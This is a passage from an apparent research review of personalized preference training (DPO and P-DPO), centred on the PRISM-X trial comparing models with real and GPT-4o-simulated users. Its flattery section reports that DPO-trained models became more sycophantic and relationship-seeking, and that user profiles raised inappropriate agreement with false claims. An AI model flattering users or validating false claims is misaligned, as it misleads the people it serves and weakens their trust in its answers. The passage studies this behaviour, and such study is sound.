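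Pairs that differ in one feature are the best way to find out what she likes, but if the inference is right, they may be the worst ones for DPO. Filtering isn't practical for her, because keeping 5% to 15% of fifty pairs leaves between two and eight. Choosing wildly different rejected drafts doesn't solve the problem either, because pairs that are too easy to tell apart teach the model little, according to *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. A reasonable compromise is to use the closely matched pairs to work out her preferences, then train on drafts that differ more clearly in the same respects, adding a small supervised term or DPO-Positive's penalty.

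The program should leave out pairs in which both drafts are refusals. If she merely picks the shorter of two refusals, DPO could make her model more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

The loss, the margin and the accuracy on pairs can all improve during displacement, so the developer has to log other things:

| What to log | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio of each preferred draft to the reference model | It drops below zero and keeps falling |
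| Log-probability of reworded versions of those drafts | It falls along with the originals |
| New answers to a fixed set of her usual requests | They omit the request or have the wrong tone |
| Refusals on a fixed set of unsafe prompts | There are fewer than before training |

The log-ratios need to be recorded separately for each draft, because an average can hide a few steep falls. A negative value after the first pass is a reason to check the other three measures before training further. If the reworded versions have become more likely and the new emails read well, the displacement is probably harmless.

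## Trials with real people and simulated users

These measurements don't show whether a user prefers the trained model to the one she started with. Testing that requires her to compare the two without knowing which is which. Kirk and colleagues ran such a comparison for P-DPO in a trial called PRISM-X. Of the 1,500 people whose ratings make up PRISM, 530 from 52 countries took part, almost two years after they had rated the original answers.

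### Four models, compared blind

Each participant compared four models. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on general preferences. Pooled DPO trained that model further on everyone's PRISM choices. P-DPO used the same choices and settings but added an embedding for each person, and each participant got the version with their own embedding.

The prompted model had no training on PRISM. Instead, its prompt described the participant. Some prompts gave only demographic details, such as age and employment. Others added the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM conversations. Some participants got the 8B version of the prompted model, and others got the 70B version.

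Each participant held four conversations: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw replies from four models side by side in random order, and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription (nobody paid). Every model had instructions to keep its replies to about 50 words.

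| | Base | Pooled DPO | P-DPO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply chosen as favorite | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to base | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to base | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, relative to base | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

P-DPO came first on every measure, but its lead over pooled DPO was small. The 1.46-point difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in rankings wasn't. Based on the rankings, a participant would place P-DPO above pooled DPO an estimated 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). This interval rules out a large average benefit from fitting the model to each person, though a few people may have gained a lot while most gained nothing.

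In the trial, P-DPO beat the base model 59% of the time and pooled DPO beat it 58% of the time, so personalization may have added little. The human study of FSPO did not include a pooled model for comparison, so its result may also have little to do with personalization.

### Where the gain came from

Pooled DPO, which had no information about the participant, raised ratings by 4.33 points, or 75% of P-DPO's 5.78-point gain. The remaining 1.46-point gap is uncertain because technical errors affected about 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model had the most. Failing on the first reply lowered a model's rating by 56 points, so the comparison depends heavily on how the analysis treats these failures. The 1.46-point figure comes from a statistical correction for them. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped the affected conversations, trials or people, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and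 0.9 points.

The pooled model most likely succeeded, despite being trained on people with contradictory wishes, because people who disagree about politics or religion still want many of the same things from an answer, such as detail that fits their question. The model may also have learned which tastes go with which topics, and returning participants may have brought up the same topics as before. Repeated topics can't be the whole explanation, because DPO's advantage was about as large in the conversations on emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't asked people to discuss.

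The trial shows that training on feedback from a diverse pool worked, but not that the diversity itself helped, because none of the four models learned from a narrower group's PRISM choices.

A direct test of personal fit would show some participants responses generated with another user's embedding. PRISM-X didn't include that condition or test P-DPO with the generic embedding, so part of P-DPO's small lead could come from its extra vectors or its two-part loss rather than from fitting the individual user.

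P-DPO also had little data on each person. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person, spread over five conversations. A first turn with four rated answers gives at most six pairs and each later turn gives one, so the average person supplied at most about 45 pairs. P-DPO used these to fit ten weights per person in a single pass over the data. PRISM-X is good evidence about personalization from a few dozen noisy choices, which is what the email user could offer. It doesn't show how P-DPO would perform with thousands of choices per person, as it had in its original test with simulated raters.

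The two-year gap may also help explain the small lead. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that their principles were stable, but their taste in particular answers may still have changed. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and daily users may no longer like the answers that impressed them when the technology was new to them. A trial that tested the model a week after collecting ratings could help show whether the small lead was due to the gap or to a shortage of data.

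### Longer answers

DPO made the model wordier. First replies from the two DPO models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted ones. People also tended to choose longer replies. Among replies with similar scores for flattery, specificity and two other traits, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favorite.

Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an adjustment for length:

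| Relative to base, before → after adjustment | Odds of being the first favorite | Odds of ranking first | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.33 → +2.54 |
| P-DPO | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.78 → +3.26 |
| Prompting | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

Much of DPO's advantage disappears. P-DPO still beats the base model on every measure, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that fitting the individual helps beyond producing longer text. This comparison can't establish that, because pooled DPO also keeps an advantage over the base model in rankings and ratings. The two DPO models now have identical odds of ranking first, and the rating gap between them has halved to 0.72 points.

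The opening choices are somewhat more favorable to P-DPO. People picked its first replies more often than the other DPO model's, and length doesn't explain this because the two models' first replies were about equally long. But the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests).

The adjustment for length may also remove some real preference from the rankings and ratings. It uses the length of the whole conversation, and people may talk longer to a model because they like it. The opening choice avoids this problem because people made it before the conversations diverged.

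For the email user, whether P-DPO produced shorter answers for people who prefer them matters more than the average. A developer could check this by comparing the length of each person's preferred answers in the training data with the length of the replies they later got. If the two were unrelated, the embeddings would have failed to capture one of the easiest preferences to learn.

### DPO against prompting

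The prompted models did worse than the base model, which had no personal information. This was mostly because their replies were short. After adjusting for length, people were as likely to pick a prompted model or rank it first as they were the base model, and only the ratings still showed a small penalty. The profile didn't help, even though it took up between 175 and 581 tokens of the prompt, compared with P-DPO's ten vectors.

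One profile that Kirk and colleagues publish suggests why. It describes a retired man in his late fifties or early sixties who wants informative, concise, neutral and respectful replies. Most people want that, so the profile gives a model very little to act on.

Participants rated the prompted 70B model 6 points lower than the prompted 8B model, and it isn't clear why, since a larger model should have made better use of the profiles. Kirk and colleagues caution that they didn't optimize the prompts and that prompting probably works better with frontier models, which are now far more capable than either Llama model. They also can't say how much more DPO would improve a model that already follows instructions well.

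The trial also can't separate the value of a profile from the value of preference training, because the DPO models were trained on PRISM and the prompted models weren't. A fairer comparison for P-DPO would have been the pooled DPO model with each person's profile in its prompt. The result doesn't contradict Thonet and colleagues, who found DPO no better than a prompt containing the same choices, because the prompts in PRISM-X contained only summaries of people's choices or no choices at all.

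Participants rated ways a model could learn about them on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, comfort and control. Written instructions scored 76, learning from their ratings of answers 73, learning from their full chat history 64, demographics 61, and tracking physical reactions such as facial expressions 36. DPO on a user's own choices is thus among the methods people find most acceptable, at least when they know it is happening.

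### Flattery

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two DPO models scored higher than the base and prompted models on sycophancy (excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement) and relationship-seeking (which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences). They were also more specific, which is presumably what users want.

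The trial estimated how strongly each trait went with higher ratings when the others stayed the same. Multiplying that by how much DPO increased the trait gives a rough idea of where the higher ratings came from:

| Trait | Increase with DPO | Effect on rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 points per unit | 2.2 points |
| Length | 297 characters | 0.64 points per 100 characters | 1.9 points |
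| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 points per unit | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 points per unit | 0.7 points |

These add up to about 6 of the roughly 7 points separating the DPO models from the other two. The estimates are correlations, so the split could be quite wrong, but it suggests that flattery and friendliness contributed less than specificity and length did.

If people reward flattery when they rate answers, the next round of preference pairs teaches the model to flatter more. Something similar happened within single conversations. When a participant became more sycophantic toward a DPO model, its next reply tended to become more sycophantic too, and the reverse also held, though more weakly. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery may have harmful long-term effects and cite other research that links it to less prosocial behavior. PRISM-X lasted under an hour per person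 on average, so it couldn't measure long-term effects.

Pooled DPO also increased flattery, so these results don't show that personalizing the training makes it worse. In the turn-by-turn analysis, P-DPO's replies scored only 0.08 points higher on sycophancy than pooled DPO's, and the two didn't differ reliably on relationship-seeking.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of open models, including OLMo and Tülu, which use DPO. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

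*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines people's choices directly and distinguishes agreement that the facts support from inappropriate agreement, such as validating a false claim. The grader in PRISM-X, by contrast, had no separate record of which claims were true. In two widely used datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, the difference was 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims where agreement was appropriate.

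Personal information in the prompt had a clearer effect. They tested 14 models on messages that each invited agreement from a particular fictional user. Adding that user's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the profile's content mattered, not just its presence. PRISM-X lacks this kind of control. The control is imperfect, though, because the messages were designed to suit the matched profile, which made that profile more relevant to the claim as well.

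This experiment changed the prompt and trained nothing, so it doesn't show what happens when DPO stores the same information in an embedding or adapter. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. Pooled training dilutes such a user's choices with everyone else's, but an adapter trained only on her choices would not, so individual adapters could give the most flattery to the users who most need correcting. A developer can test for this by giving each adapter the same false claims before and after training.

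### GPT-4o as a stand-in for each participant

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the trial with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the four conversations the real person had held and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models, as most simulated evaluations do.

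The simulated users' average scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the real participants' scores, at 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did. Those who read the real conversations wrongly ranked pooled DPO narrowly ahead of P-DPO, but the two models were close.

Individually, they did badly. The table compares each set of rankings with the person's own using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

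| Source of the ranking | Named the person's favorite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

People's own ratings are the benchmark because nobody is perfectly consistent. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

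According to the trial's statistical model of the rankings, P-DPO took about 31% of first places. A program that ignored the participant and named P-DPO every time would therefore have done about as well as GPT-4o, which scored 32.3% when given a profile and four conversations.

Simulated users can match people well as a group but poorly as individuals. Like people, they prefer long, specific and somewhat flattering answers, and those preferences largely determine which model wins on average. Their errors about individual people tend to cancel out over 1,855 rankings, but a test of personalization is supposed to measure those individual differences.

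Some of the errors came from the order of presentation. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last model best only 7.2% of the time. People were close to even, at 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, which stops this bias from favoring one model overall but doesn't make any single ranking more accurate.

The simulated users also talked differently from real people. Given the same instructions, they raised topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine. The simulated users wrote polished messages, recited details from their profiles and readily agreed with whatever the model told them. They averaged 3.4 on the 10-point sycophancy scale, compared with 1.2 for real people.

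The models were more sycophantic and much more opinionated overall with simulated users than with real people. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model's next reply became less flattering, whereas with real people it became more flattering. A developer who tested only on simulated users would miss how flattery builds up in real conversations.

### Editing summaries for an audience

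Participants in PRISM-X judged answers, while those in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) made edits, which can serve as preference pairs. GPT-4o summarized short Wikipedia articles, and participants revised each summary to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The setup simplifies PRELUDE, the benchmark with a simulated editor that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues criticized.

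The trial compared two ways of learning from the edits with a baseline that did not use them. One method put the last five summaries and their edited versions in the prompt as examples. The other kept a running list of preferences inferred from the edits. No model was trained on the edits, so the trial tests simulated users and not DPO.

When GPT-4o did the editing, both methods beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving. When people did the editing, the summaries came no closer to the edited versions over ten articles if the system used examples. They came closer if it used the running list, but all eight people in that group seemed mostly to delete sentences without rewriting anything. Gröner and Chiou suspect these people were tired because that version loaded slowly, and conclude that neither method helped.

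GPT-4o and people edited the summaries quite differently. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's were also easier to read and used a less varied vocabulary. It rewrote readily and consistently, which gave the system a clear style to copy. Without a separate step to check first whether a summary needed changes, it rewrote even suitable ones.

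The human trial is too small to show that the methods don't work. It recruited 76 people but kept 30, after removing those who finished in under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. The three groups had between 8 and 13 members, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also wrote for an assigned audience, which is a different task from expressing their own taste.

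The deletions still show how a draft can sway a real editor, since many people accepted the draft as a starting point and cut it down. If a program turned such edits into preference pairs, DPO would train the model to write shorter summaries. That would suit the email user, but it would be a mistake for someone who cut sentences only because cutting was quicker than rewriting. To check, the program could occasionally ask an editor to write a summary from scratch and compare its length with that of the edited ones.

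### Methods tested only on simulated users

Most of the large gains from personalization come from tests with simulated users, and they can shrink with real people. In the original tests of P-DPO, GPT-4o played people from PRISM, and P-DPO beat pooled DPO 60% to 66% of the time. With real people from PRISM, P-DPO won 51% of the time. These results aren't strictly comparable because the earlier test had weaknesses. Simulation also doesn't explain the whole difference, since the simulated users in PRISM-X found little difference between the two models too.

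The problem is worse when the simulated users have simple, strong tastes, like FaST's barbarian or the raters who always picked the shorter summary. Results from such users show that a method can learn a consistent preference from a certain number of choices, but not how many choices a real person would have to make or whether she would notice the difference.

Simulated users are still useful for cheap early tests. They can show that a method fails even when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, and PRISM-X suggests that they can rank models that differ substantially on average. A developer could also test whether a method fits individual users by having them judge answers meant for someone else, a control that GRAVITY lacked.

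A method that passes still needs a trial with people. In a blind test, the email user would compare drafts from her own adapter with drafts of similar length from the pooled model and from a colleague's adapter. Confirming a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons, by the formula used earlier for detecting a preference. She can't supply that many, but a service with 200 users could get them by asking each user for four.
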